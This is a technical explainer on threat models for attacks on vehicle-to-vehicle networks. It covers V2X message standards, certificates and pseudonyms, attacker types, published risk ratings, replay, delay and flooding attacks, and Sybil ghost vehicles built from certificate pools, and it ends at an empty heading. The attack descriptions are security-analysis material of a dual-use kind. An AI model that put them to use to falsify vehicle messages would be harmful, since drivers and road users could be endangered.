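# Threat models for attacks on vehicle-to-vehicle networks: how false inputs could spread between connected cars

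## How connected cars exchange information

A vehicular ad hoc network (VANET) is a radio network that vehicles form directly with one another and with roadside units. Researchers have worked on VANETs since about 2001, mainly hoping to prevent crashes. Communication between vehicles is called V2V. The wider term V2X (vehicle-to-everything) also covers communication with roadside units, pedestrians who carry a suitable device, and the mobile phone network. These links are useful because neither a driver nor a camera can see through a lorry, but a car on the far side can radio back its own position or that of a cyclist its sensors have detected.

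Two families of radio technology carry this traffic. One is IEEE 802.11p, an adaptation of Wi-Fi that Europeans call ITS-G5. The other, cellular V2X, comes from mobile phone technology and includes a mode that lets cars communicate directly, without a base station. Both can carry the same messages, so a country's choice between them has little effect on the security analysis.

That argument has five premises: an attacker can get hold of a sender that other cars accept as genuine; false data from it changes a receiving car's picture of the road; the changed picture leads to a wrong manoeuvre; the effect reaches vehicles beyond the first; and the receivers' own checks do not stop it. All five depend on how the messages work.

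### The three standard messages

The most basic message that connected cars exchange is the state message, a frequent broadcast of a car's position, speed and heading. It is called the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) in Europe and the Basic Safety Message (BSM) in the United States. The two contain the same information under different standards, according to *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021), a threat assessment from the chip maker Qualcomm. The European telecommunications standards body, ETSI (2023), also provides for the message to include the car's dimensions, type and role in traffic, such as ambulance or bus.

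A car sends between one and ten state messages a second. At least every 100 milliseconds, its software compares the car's current state with the last message and transmits again if the heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, the position by more than 4 metres or the speed by more than half a metre per second. At a steady 50 km/h, a car covers 4 metres in just under 0.3 seconds, so it sends about three messages a second, while a stationary car sends one. On a crowded ITS-G5 channel, congestion control can lengthen the interval between messages to at most one second. Messages are broadcast over a single hop, so only stations in direct radio range receive them, typically within a few hundred metres in the open and less among buildings. Bauder (2023), in *Cooperative Awareness Messages*, noted that the connected cars Volkswagen was then selling in Europe already used this messaging service.

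A car sends an event warning only when something has happened. Europe's version is the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM), which ETSI last specified in 2024. When an application in the car detects a hazard or an abnormal traffic condition, it sends the event's type and position to the stations inside a chosen destination area. DENMs have no fixed rate. The application starts the transmission, can repeat it at an interval, and ends it. Other stations may forward the warning, so the area can extend past the sender's radio range. The sender can later update or cancel the warning, and a different station can send a "negation", which declares that the event is over. A false DENM could therefore remove a real warning or report an event that never happened.

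Perception messages report things that do not send state messages, such as pedestrians, deer and twenty-year-old cars. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) defines the European version, the Collective Perception Message (CPM). It mainly lists objects that the sender's cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners) have detected. Every entry must have an identifier, a position and a time of measurement. Speed, acceleration, size, class (such as pedestrian or passenger car) and a quality score are optional. The sender attaches a margin of error, at 95% confidence, to each item of motion data. The sender may also describe its sensors and the stretches of road they cover, so a receiver can infer that a space is empty.

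Every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, the sending software selects which objects on its list to report. It includes a vehicle if the vehicle is new, if its position, speed or heading has changed by more than the thresholds used for the state message (4 metres, half a metre per second, 4 degrees), or if a full second has passed since it was last included. The rule for pedestrians, cyclists and animals is looser. The software includes new ones immediately, and once any of them has gone unreported for half a second, it should include all of them together. The perception message also travels only one hop over the direct radio link.

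The United States and China have their own standards for the same purpose. The American standard, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), applies to both vehicles and roadside units. Its message is called the Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM), according to GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE VRU Standards Development*. Sensor sharing is less mature than the state message. *UPER bit incompatibility of different ANS.1 Compilers* (Neumann, 2024) states that, as of May 2024, industry did not yet consider the 2023 European specification ready for production and a revision was under way.

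### One message, from sensor to neighbour

Car A may have a clear view of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, while the van blocks Car B's view from the other direction.

Car A's camera and lidar each detect the pedestrian, and its software merges the two detections into one object, which it tracks over time. The software gives the object a quality score from 0 to 15, which is the average of three ratings: how long the software has been tracking the object, how confident the detector is, and how consistently the detector has found it. Under ETSI's recommended settings, the car's messages include only objects that score above 3. In *Generation Rules for the Collective Perception Service*, Garlichs, Günther and Wolf (2019) wanted a confidence filter of this sort to keep out "ghost" objects, which appear in the data but don't exist on the road. The filter helps against ordinary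 sensor noise but gives no protection against a dishonest sender, because the sender computes the score.

The software then encodes the pedestrian's position as an offset from car A's, adds the time of measurement and packs the data into a compact binary form. In dense traffic, the list of objects can exceed the radio's maximum packet size. If it does, the software splits the list into several messages, each readable without the others, and puts the highest-priority objects first. Car A signs each message and broadcasts it. The radio may delay or drop a message if the channel is busy, so a missing report does not prove that a car deliberately withheld it.

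Car B receives the broadcast. Its software verifies the signature and the certificate, and checks that the certificate allows the sender to send this type of message. If the content does not match those permissions, the software must discard the message. ETSI lists checking whether the content is plausible as optional for both state and perception messages, so a receiver can comply with both specifications without checking whether the pedestrian is there.

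Car B must now add the pedestrian to its own record of its surroundings, a database called the Local Dynamic Map. Ansari and colleagues describe this as a second round of merging, in which the software combines received objects with those from the car's own sensors and stores a single list. The report gives the pedestrian's position relative to car A, so car B needs both cars' positions to place the pedestrian. These normally come from satellite navigation, and both are slightly wrong. *Object Quality in the Context of the ETSI Collective Perception Service* (2019), from the automotive industry's CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, notes that a car measures its own speed very accurately and has a fixed, known length, while its absolute position carries a satellite error. Honest reports will therefore differ slightly from what the receiver's own sensors detect. A receiver that rejected every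 mismatch would discard a lot of good data, but tolerating small mismatches gives an attacker some room to send false data that will be accepted.

Finally, an application uses the map to estimate the risk of a collision with the pedestrian, and either warns the driver or, where the car allows it, takes corrective action itself. Ansari and colleagues list several functions that would benefit from perception messages, including intersection collision warnings, electronic brake lights (an alert that a vehicle further ahead is braking hard), warnings of pedestrians on a crossing, and warnings for merging where the view is blocked. SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) covers a similar range, from driver assistance to connected automation. The level of automation matters a lot, because a driver who receives a false warning can look up and see an empty road,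 while an automated brake has no such check unless its designers have built one in.

### Certificates, pseudonyms and what a signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The sender computes the signature from the message and a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. The public key comes in a certificate, a short file that an authority has signed to vouch for the holder.

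Cars obtain certificates in two stages. A car first enrols with an authority, which confirms that the device is legitimate and issues it a long-term credential. The car then uses that credential to request short-lived certificates, which ETSI calls "authorization tickets", for its everyday messages. These short-lived certificates work as pseudonyms and contain neither the owner's name nor the number plate.

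Connected cars change their certificates from time to time to protect privacy. If a car broadcast its position several times a second under one lasting identity, anyone with a few roadside antennas could log its journeys. ETSI sets out what else has to change at the same moment to prevent others from linking the old and new identities. The station's identification number changes too, and the car may not send anything more under the old one. Every object in its perception messages gets a new random number and appears as newly detected, because a neighbour could otherwise recognise the sender by the unbroken numbering of the objects around it. The car may also leave out the description of its sensors for a while, since an unusual set of sensors could identify it.

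Changing pseudonyms weakens security because a car's new messages contain nothing that ties it to its earlier record. A neighbour that has detected a false report from the car therefore cannot rely on the old identifier to recognise and ignore it. Linking one pseudonym to the next requires either continuous observation of the car or help from the authorities that issued the certificates.

Certificates also limit what their holder may send. For state messages, separate permissions cover emergency vehicles, public transport, dangerous goods and roadworks, as well as requests for right of way or for a free crossing at a traffic light. A private car's certificate would not authorize it to identify itself as an ambulance that needs the road clear. For perception messages, however, the permission field in the 2023 specification holds only a version number, so any car allowed to send them may report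 any object. The certificate also does not record which sensors the car has. Ansari and colleagues suggested adding this information to give receivers an authenticated statement of the sender's capabilities.

A valid signature is good evidence that an enrolled device produced the message and that nobody altered it in transit. Signatures therefore exclude outsiders who have a radio but no credentials. They don't show that the content is true, because the car signs the message only after measuring, merging and encoding the data, and a signature doesn't protect those earlier steps. If the car's owner has tampered with the software, or someone has fooled the lidar with a laser, the result is what Ansari and colleagues call "authenticated-but-wrong" data.

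According to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a receiver that cannot verify data with its own sensors has to trust the sender. This is awkward for a technology meant to show cars what they cannot see. A message about the pedestrian behind the van is most valuable to car B because its sensors cannot detect the pedestrian, which is also why car B is least able to check that message.

### Raw data, features and object lists

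Perception messages describe objects that the sending car has already detected. Cars could share less processed data, and much of the research assumes that they do. Combining sensor information from several vehicles into one picture is called collective perception, or cooperative perception. Its three versions differ in what the cars send.

In raw sharing, which papers call early fusion, a car sends its unprocessed sensor readings, such as the point cloud from its lidar. The receiver adds these points to its own and runs its detector on the combined set. This preserves all the sensor data but requires a lot of bandwidth. A lidar that records 100,000 points per sweep, with four 4-byte numbers per point, produces 1.6 megabytes per sweep, or 128 megabits per second at ten sweeps a second. An ITS-G5 channel normally runs at about 6 megabits per second, which all the cars in range have to share.

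In feature-level sharing, or intermediate fusion, a car sends data from partway through its detector's processing. A typical neural network first turns the points into a grid seen from above, in which each cell holds a few dozen numbers summarising what lies there, and later turns the grid into boxes around objects. The car sends the grid, and the receiver's network combines it with its own. An uncompressed grid may be no smaller than the raw data. One with 100 by 250 cells and 64 four-byte numbers per cell takes up 6.4 megabytes. Designers therefore compress the grid heavily or send only the cells where something seems to be. Even after hundredfold compression, sending ten such grids a second would need about 5 megabits per second, so one car would use most of the channel. The two networks also have to be compatible, which would be difficult for rival manufacturers to arrange.

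With object-level sharing, or late fusion, the car sends only its finished list of detected objects. Twenty objects at about 40 bytes each, plus a signature and a header, come to roughly a kilobyte, or 80 kilobits per second at ten messages a second. Weak evidence is lost, however. If two cars each pick up the same cyclist too faintly to count as a detection, neither list will include the cyclist, although combining the cars' points or features might have revealed one.

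Standards bodies have settled on sharing object lists. Garlichs and colleagues, who took part in the European work, wrote that it focused on processed perception data "rather than sharing raw-sensor data", and SAE International likewise defines data elements that describe detected objects. Most research on attacks, by contrast, studies feature-level sharing, because designers of collective perception have looked there for the best accuracy per bit. A false entry in an object list describes an object, so a person or a simple rule can check whether it makes sense. To falsify features, an attacker has to alter thousands of numbers that have no plain meaning and work out how the receiver's neural network will respond to them. Attack success rates measured in one setting therefore can't be assumed to apply to the other.

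### How researchers score detection

Two measures recur in nearly every experiment on collective perception. Intersection over union (IoU) expresses how well two boxes overlap, usually the box a detector has drawn and the true outline of the object. It is the area the boxes share, divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / (area of box 1 + area of box 2 − area of overlap)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. The score falls quickly as the boxes move apart. A box 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, about the footprint of a car, has an area of 8 square metres. Shifting it half a metre sideways leaves an overlap of 6 square metres with its original position, out of 10 covered in total, so the IoU is 0.6. Shifting it a full metre sideways reduces the overlap to 4 square metres out of 12, for an IoU of 0.33. A one-metre shift along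 the car's length also gives 0.6, though it may matter more or less to a driver than the sideways shift, depending on where the car is heading.

Researchers then choose a threshold, commonly 0.5 or 0.7, above which a box counts as a correct detection. This choice can affect whether an attack is reported to have "removed" an object. The box that sits half a metre to one side is a hit at 0.5 but a miss at 0.7, even though the receiving car would still have an obstacle in its map at nearly the right place.

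Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance over all objects in a set of scenes. The calculation ranks the detections by confidence, then goes down the list and computes precision and recall at each step. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the average of the precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 1. For example, suppose there are two real cars and the detector makes three detections, which in order of confidence are correct, false and correct. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first car and 2/3 when it finds the second, so AP is the average of the two, about 0.83.

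If the false detection ranks last instead, AP is 1, because both real cars are counted before it. A ghost car detected with low confidence can therefore leave AP unchanged and still make a vehicle brake, if the planning software acts on detections at that confidence level. AP also averages over all objects in view, so a detector that finds 99 of 100 objects and makes no false detections scores 0.99, whether it misses a car parked in a side street or a pedestrian directly in front of the vehicle.

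## What the attacker is assumed to control

A threat model describes the attacker assumed in a security analysis, including what they can reach (the radio channel, a car's software, its sensors), what they know, what equipment and how many vehicles they have, and what they want. It also lists what the analysis excludes. Without these details, it is hard to judge a claim such as "a false message can make a car brake", which may be true if the attacker has rebuilt the computer in their own car but false if they are standing at the roadside with a radio.

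Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, proposes, but does not test, a defence against three kinds of attacker. The first is an insider who operates an enrolled car with valid credentials and can therefore send signed false messages. The second is an outsider within radio range who can't sign messages but can jam the channel, counterfeit satellite navigation signals and replay recorded messages. The third takes part in the shared training of the detection software to corrupt it. Medam excludes physical tampering with a car's hardware, malicious firmware from suppliers, and any attack that needs prolonged physical access.

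These exclusions leave a gap, because tampering with one's own car is among the most obvious ways to become Medam's insider. Someone designing defences for receivers can reasonably ignore how the attacker became an insider, since the receiver faces the same false message either way, but anyone judging how likely the attack is needs to know this.

Attacks also differ in the knowledge and resources they assume. Some attacks on perception software require white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the internal parameters of the target model. Others require one car to appear under several identities at once.

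### The argument in five premises

Stated more exactly, the five premises are:

1. The attacker can get false data accepted, meaning that receivers treat it as coming from a legitimate sender.
2. The false data changes the receiver's picture of the road.
3. The changed picture changes how the receiver drives.
4. The effect reaches vehicles beyond the first receiver.
5. The receivers' checks do not stop it in time.

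An attack spreads only if all five premises hold. Even if each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance that all five hold would be only about 33%. These figures are illustrative, and the real odds will differ between attackers and between cars.

A crash that involves only the first receiver doesn't require premise 4, which covers two situations. Several receivers may act on the same false report at once, because cars broadcast their messages. Or one car may act on the report and brake, and the traffic behind, which never received the message, has to respond to the braking.

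Premise 5 is harder to state precisely, because a check can detect a false report and still leave the attacker with what they wanted. Ansari and colleagues describe a car that gives equal weight to its own sensors and to V2X data. An attacker reports ghost vehicles ahead of the car and claims that one of them is braking hard. The car's software detects the conflict with its sensors and switches to a fail-safe mode, so the attacker has changed how the car drives even though the check worked. The danger depends on the fail-safe mode, since stopping in a motorway lane is much worse than handing control to an alert driver.

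"In time" also needs a definition. Medam limits all security processing to the 100 milliseconds between state messages, and allows 10 milliseconds of that for the car's own check. This limit is strict, because a receiver could wait for a second or third message before braking, although it would then react later to real emergencies.

### Kinds of attacker

Whether an attacker can get false data accepted depends first on who they are. Four distinctions between attackers go back to Maxim Raya and Jean-Pierre Hubaux, who worked on VANET security in the 2000s. An internal attacker is an authenticated member of the network, while an external one cannot sign messages properly. A malicious attacker wants to do harm regardless of the effort or consequences, while a rational one wants personal benefit and is therefore more predictable. An active attacker sends messages or signals, while a passive one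 only listens. A local attacker has limited reach, while an extended one controls vehicles or base stations scattered across the network.

Ansari and colleagues use a 2018 classification by Jean-Philippe Monteuuis and co-authors that also separates direct from indirect attackers. A direct attacker attacks the main target itself, while an indirect attacker reaches it through something else, for example by deceiving the sensors of a car that then reports the false detection.

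Passive attackers mainly threaten privacy. *V2X Wardriving* (Schuster and Puch, 2026) shows how much an outsider can learn by listening. Schuster and Puch, from the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC, travelled with a receiver and recorded the messages that cars and roadside units were broadcasting. They could often infer a car's model from its dimensions and the issuer of its certificate, and they built a check that compared its reported speed with the local limit. Listening adds no false data to the network, so only active attackers bear on the five premises.

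The distinctions clearly separate three active attackers: an owner who alters their own car so that others give way, an intruder who takes over someone else's car through the internet, and a person who places a deceptive object beside the road.

| Distinction | Owner who alters their car | Remote intruder | Person who places an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal or external | Internal | External, then internal after taking over a car | External throughout |
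| Malicious or rational | Usually rational | Either | Usually malicious |
| Active or passive | Active | Active | Active, though they send nothing |
| Local or extended | Local | Extended if one flaw opens many cars | Local |
| Direct or indirect | Direct | Indirect, through the hijacked car | Indirect, through the deceived car |

The owner fits the scheme well. An owner who wants a clear road does not want to cause a pile-up, especially one they could be caught in, so any crash would be a side effect.

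A remote intruder's reach depends on how many cars a single flaw exposes. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 researchers found an authorisation flaw in Kia's connected cars that allowed remote control starting from only a licence plate number. A flaw of that kind could turn a single remote intruder into an extended attacker, and any false messages would carry an innocent owner's certificate.

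The person with the deceptive object fits these assumptions worst, because they have no credentials and no radio. Contrary to the usual reasoning, signatures don't exclude them, because the car they deceive is a legitimate member of the network and signs its mistaken report like any other. Premise 1 therefore holds without anyone obtaining a key if the object fools the car's sensors, which remains uncertain.

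### Sixteen attacks on perception messages

In their 2021 threat assessment, Ansari and colleagues assumed an attacker who could set any part of a perception message to any value. They worked from ETSI's 2019 technical report on the service, which predates the 2023 specification. They chose the report over the American and Chinese documents because it was free to read. Of the 16 attacks they identified, 13 relate to particular rules in the report, and the other three would apply under any standard.

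Each attack was rated high, medium or low on three criteria. Reproducibility is how easily someone could repeat the attack. Impact ranges from minor harm, through moderate damage such as a traffic jam, to catastrophic damage such as an accident. Stealthiness is how hard the attack is to detect. The overall risk is the rating that at least two criteria share, or medium if all three differ.

Ansari and colleagues count two high-risk attacks, six medium and eight low in their summary, but their detailed tables list one high, six medium and nine low. Two ratings in the tables also don't follow the majority rule. One is too high and the other too low, so correcting both leaves the table totals unchanged.

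The attack rated high in the tables is a false report of an object's distance, which makes the object seem to appear suddenly in front of another vehicle. Ansari and colleagues expected that this could make the vehicle react abruptly and collide. They rated the attack's stealthiness as medium because a quick check with the receiver's own sensors should reveal the discrepancy, though this check works only where those sensors can see the reported location.

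The medium risks include falsely declaring a stretch of road empty and blinding a car's lidar and camera with lasers. The low risks include mannequins placed on the road and a lorry-sized box on wheels. Cars may misclassify these objects but would be right to avoid them, since they are real obstacles.

The reproducibility ratings are the ones that bear on premise 1, and they are the weakest part of the assessment. Ansari and colleagues write that most of the attacks are highly reproducible, but in their tables only three are rated high, while five are medium and eight are low. In all three of the highly rated attacks, someone alters the data inside the sending car before the car signs it. Rating them this way assumes that the attacker already has access to that part of the car's electronics. Carrying a mannequin to the road is rated low because of the effort involved, although most people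 would find that easier than altering data inside a car.

None of the 16 attacks received a high rating for stealthiness, and 11 received a low one, usually because a false message carries the attacker's certificate, so receivers can tell who sent it. This reasoning fits an owner who alters their own car, although changing pseudonyms make the owner harder to follow. It doesn't fit a remote intruder, because the certificate identifies the hijacked car. Ansari and colleagues recognise this problem for laser blinding, where they call the attacker extremely hard to find. Other cars may even blame the blinded car, since it fails to report objects it should have detected.

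The majority rule can also hide severe outcomes. Interfering with the clocks that cars use to synchronise their data has a high impact rating because it would make most calculations of time and distance wrong. The overall risk is still rated low because the other two ratings are low. A road safety authority would probably want to distinguish rare catastrophes from frequent minor problems.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Ansari and colleagues did not run the attacks on cars or in a simulation. Their definition of impact includes surrounding vehicles, but they did not estimate how many a false report would affect. They also left out raw and feature-level sharing, which the standard does not use. Most importantly for premise 1, they did not examine how someone would come to control an enrolled car.

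### Getting hold of a car with valid keys

The simplest way for an attacker to control an enrolled device is to buy a new car. Enrolment authorities check that a device is legitimate, and the one in an ordinary new car passes. The owner also has unlimited time alone with the hardware, an advantage that Medam's threat model excludes.

The car will sign data that its owner has already altered, so the owner doesn't have to extract the signing key, which the manufacturer may have stored in a tamper-resistant chip. To prevent such tampering, the manufacturer would have to protect the whole path from sensor to signature, including the software that merges detections and the wiring between the car's computers.

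Some results from real cars suggest that this path has few plausibility checks. Schuster and Puch recorded messages from a Volkswagen ID.4 on the A99 motorway near Munich. The messages reported that the car was travelling at more than 580 km/h against the traffic, drifting and straddling two lanes. A positioning fault seems more likely than an attack, but the car still broadcast a speed that a simple upper limit would have caught.

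Using their own ID.4, the same researchers triggered a stationary-vehicle warning through actions that any driver could take, but other vehicles did not display it. Schuster and Puch note that cars show warnings only when they are relevant, under conditions that each manufacturer sets. Premise 2 therefore does not necessarily follow from premise 1, since a legitimate sender can transmit a message without any visible effect on its neighbours. The warning was also true, because the car was stationary, and an attacker would need a further step to get a car to sign a false one.

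Schuster and Puch needed valid certificates for many of the tests they planned with their own messages, but they had limited access to the system that issues them. To imitate an approaching emergency vehicle, they would have needed a certificate valid for that purpose. They report that short-lived certificates are valid for seven days, so a thief who copied one and its key would soon need another. Someone in control of the entire car could let it request new certificates in the normal way.

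Premise 1 is quite plausible for a skilled owner with one car, although the evidence comes from how the system works rather than from a documented case. Becoming an extended attacker by buying or altering cars one at a time is expensive, so the attacker would need either a software flaw that many cars share or a source of certificates.

#### Breaking in through software

Software flaws in cars are common. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analysed 413 automotive vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024. Applications outside the car accounted for 36.2% of them, chips and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics, which records and transmits data about the car, for 14.8% (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). About 45% were rated high severity, and the share involving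 apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the 2010s (Nordqvist, 2026, *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*).

These figures count reported flaws, not cars that someone could take over. Basu told Öz that not every flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to driving controls. Only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

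The study is also mostly about software other than V2X units, as an earlier paper by two of the same researchers helps show. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) sorted 1,663 flaws reported from 2018 to September 2024 by the part of the system they affected. It put short-range V2X radio in a "communication platform" class with Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and other links. That class contains 23 flaws, or 1.4% of the total, and at most some of them concern V2X. The small number is not good evidence that V2X units are secure, because researchers can only report flaws in equipment they have examined, and far more cars have Bluetooth than V2X.

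Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that flaws in cars can be exploited. They collected 649 vulnerabilities and confirmed each one on a real vehicle. Of these, 592 came from eight contests held in China between January 2023 and April 2024, which involved 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Teams first had about two weeks with a test car and its app. They then had to repeat the attack on another car of the same model, to which they had no legitimate access. This second stage is close to the remote intruder's position.

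Cloud platforms accounted for 37.8% of the flaws and infotainment systems for 32.0%. The most common type, at 36.4%, was faulty authorisation, such as weak passwords or functions open to unauthorised people. Wang and colleagues have no separate category for V2X radio, and their "radio" category covers things like contactless keys and satellite receivers. Five flaws involved false satellite signals, which could affect V2X indirectly, because a car that miscalculates its position would broadcast the error in its state messages.

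An intruder who enters through an app or the entertainment system must still reach the data that the V2X unit signs. This is possible in principle. Öz recounts that in 2015 researchers entered a Jeep Cherokee through its infotainment system and interfered with driving functions, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Basu recommends separating the driving systems from entertainment and externally connected components so that a breach in one does not automatically reach the other. How well a manufacturer does this will largely determine whether a flaw in the entertainment system can affect nearby cars.

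Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes what an attacker could do after gaining control of one computer on a car's internal network. Researchers found seven flaws in CAN XL, a new standard for communication between a car's computers, and confirmed them in commercial hardware on a test bench that imitated a vehicle network. The attacker could intercept and replace messages from other computers, or take a chosen computer offline. If the network carried sensor data to the car's V2X unit, the attacker could change the data before the unit signed it. But the flaws don't provide a way into the car, and few production vehicles use CAN XL yet.

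There is good evidence that attackers can remotely compromise a car's connected services and entertainment system. That they could then reach the V2X unit is an inference from how cars are built. If an attacker did reach it, the consequences would be larger than for a single altered car, because every car of that model runs the same software.

#### Weak certificate issuers

An attacker who obtained certificates directly from a careless issuer would not need a car. They could send signed messages from any suitable radio and, with enough certificates, pose as several vehicles.

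Europe has more than one certificate issuer. Schuster and Puch explain that a central body maintains a list of trusted root authorities, including one run for the EU, one run by the company Microsec and one belonging to Volkswagen. Each root has its own authorities below it for long-term credentials and short-lived certificates. Pilot projects, test operations and production have separate levels. This arrangement lets cars from different manufacturers trust one another, but a mistake by one production issuer could affect receivers from all of those manufacturers.

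The security researcher Q Misell examined this system in a 2026 talk, *All Cars Are Broadcasting*. Laskov's short summary of the talk, *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard*, reports that the European security architecture is sound, that the problems are in its implementation, and that the weakest link is "the organizations responsible for establishing trust". C-ITS (cooperative intelligent transport systems) is the European name for V2X services.

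If that judgement is right, it matters more than any flaw in an individual car. But Laskov reports it secondhand, in one line, and gives no example, such as a certificate issued to someone not entitled to it. The restrictions that Schuster and Puch encountered suggest the opposite, at least for researchers who apply openly. Someone willing to deceive an issuer or break into its systems might have more success.

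## False reports a vehicle makes about itself

An attacker who controls an enrolled car can mislead nearby cars by changing the values in that car's state messages, or by sending event warnings about braking or accidents that never happened. The attacker does not need to understand the other cars' software or touch their sensors.

Many of the possible changes to a state message would achieve little. *VASP* (Ansari, Petit and colleagues, 2023), from the Qualcomm group that wrote the 2021 threat assessment, presents an open-source simulator with 68 attacks on the American version of the message. More than half falsify the car's size, heading or rate of turning, and the group rated nearly all of these as low risk. Other cars can steer clear of a vehicle that reports an enormous size, and a receiver can work out the true rate of turning from two successive headings. False positions, speeds and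 accelerations are more serious because safety applications base their calculations on them.

The risk also depends on whether a car overstates or understates its speed. An intersection assistant estimates when two cars will reach a junction and warns the driver if the times are similar. If a car overstates its speed, others expect it too early and wait, which delays them. If it understates its speed, others may think they can cross before it arrives. Ansari and colleagues rated overstated speed as a medium risk and understated speed as a high one. A false report that suppresses a warning is also harder for the victim to notice, because the display shows nothing unusual.

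Roadside equipment also uses state messages. *A Multi-Resolution Simulation Platform for Transportation System Security Testing and Evaluation* (Feng, Ukkusuri and colleagues, 2025) models an attack on traffic lights whose timing is based on messages from approaching cars. The attacker's car drives normally but reports that it is slowing down. The calculated arrival time is then too late, and the light may stay green longer than necessary while cross traffic waits.

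### What signatures and timestamps stop

Falsification means putting untrue values into a new message. Signatures stop outsiders from doing this, but not insiders.

Replay means recording a genuine message and transmitting it again. The copy's signature is still valid because the message has not changed. But the message includes the time it was generated, a field that ETSI (2024) covers in its conformance tests for signed messages, so a receiver with an accurate clock can reject a copy that is several seconds old. A copy sent sooner may still pass, but it mostly repeats information nearby cars already have. It is more misleading if an accomplice retransmits it somewhere else, which researchers call a wormhole attack. *Context-Aware Intrusion Detection in Vehicular Communication Networks* (Khan, Ta and colleagues, 2025) explains that receivers can counter this by limiting how far a message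 may have travelled.

An insider can get past a timestamp check by copying old values into a new message, adding the current time, and signing it with the car's own key. Strictly speaking, this is falsification, although simulators that have attackers reuse received data often label it replay.

A delay attack uses true information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) defines delayed messages as ones with correct values that a car deliberately sends late. At 100 km/h, a one-second delay leaves the reported position 28 metres behind the real one. If the message still contains the true time of measurement, the receiver can discard it or allow for the movement since then. If the attacker has entered a later time, the receiver cannot detect the delay from the timestamp and treats the old position as current.

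Signatures and timestamps are least useful against flooding, in which an attacker sends far more messages than the standards permit. A receiver can discard messages with bad signatures, or ignore a sender that exceeds ten state messages a second, but the transmissions have already occupied the channel, so genuine messages may arrive late or not at all. An attacker can also stop sending messages, which Ansari and colleagues rated as a low risk because other cars' sensors can still detect the vehicle.

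### Ghost vehicles and the Sybil attack

A ghost vehicle exists only in messages. The attacker's car can keep reporting its true position while a separate stream of messages describes the ghost. In a Sybil attack, one sender appears as several vehicles at once. Ansari and colleagues give the example of an attacker who creates enough ghosts to imitate a traffic jam, which makes an approaching car brake. Ghosts can also support one another's reports, because a receiver that gives more weight to a hazard report when several cars agree would count every ghost as an independent source.

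Each ghost needs its own certificate to pass as a separate car, so the number of certificates a car holds at the same time limits the number of ghosts. With *n* valid certificates, an attacker can maintain the real car and *n* − 1 ghosts at once, or *n* ghosts if the real car stops transmitting.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the credential system developed for the United States. It uses a pooling approach from Europe's CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, in which a car has 20 to 40 certificates valid at once. One altered car could then produce 19 to 39 ghosts besides itself. If each stationary ghost took up seven metres of road, they would fill about 130 to 270 metres of a single lane, or a third of that across three lanes. The car's radio could easily send their messages, since a stationary car sends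 only one state message a second. The consortium's figure is an industry design, and EU policy may set a different ceiling. A ceiling of 100 certificates, for example, would allow 99 ghosts.

Designers could remove most of this problem by issuing certificates whose validity periods don't overlap, so that a car has only one identity at any moment. Two earlier projects, SeVeCom in Europe and Safety Pilot in the United States, proposed this. But cars would then have to change pseudonyms at fixed times, possibly in the middle of a near-collision, when their neighbours most need to track them without interruption. Another solution lets the validity periods overlap but stores the keys in a tamper-resistant chip that signs with only one at a time.

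The limit can also be too low. An attacker with several altered cars has several pools of certificates, and a car that obtained a full set from each of several issuers could exceed the intended number. The limit also applies only to ghosts that send their own messages, and a perception message can list many nonexistent objects under one certificate.

### One false braking warning and three receivers

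Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on an open motorway, and a nearby attacker broadcasts validly signed messages that appear to come from a ghost vehicle braking hard 50 metres ahead. According to Ansari and colleagues' summary of the SAE standard, the receiver's brake-warning application checks whether the message has its "hard braking" flag set, whether the sender is in front, and whether it is within a certain safety distance. The attacker controls the flag and the reported position, so a well-placed ghost passes all three checks.

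If the car only warns its driver, some drivers, particularly distracted ones, will brake before checking the road, but many will just ease off the accelerator. Repeated false alarms could do more damage in the long run by teaching drivers to ignore real ones.

If a car travelling at about 100 km/h braked at 7 metres per second squared on V2X data alone, it would stop in about four seconds and 55 metres, in a motorway lane with traffic behind it. Even if the software cancelled the braking after one second, the car would have slowed by about 25 km/h.

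In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated receivers that accept messages without question. The simulation had 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 (20%) were attackers. Another 150 adjusted their speed in response to messages they received, giving emergency-braking requests priority over all others. False messages led to only five emergency-braking requests in the run devoted to attacks on safety applications, and two in a run that mixed all types of attack. Only some of the attackers were faking emergency braking, and a receiver reacts only if the reported event is relevant to it. Still, a false braking warning seems to need good timing and placement to have any effect, even on cars that don't question it.

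A car that requires confirmation from its own sensors would ignore a false report of a vehicle 50 metres ahead on an open road, because its radar would detect nothing there. If a lorry blocks the view, though, this rule would make the car ignore genuine warnings as well as false ones. A car with a less strict rule might increase its gap to the lorry and wait for more evidence, which would cause little disruption if the warning were false.

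### Simulations in which nobody reacts

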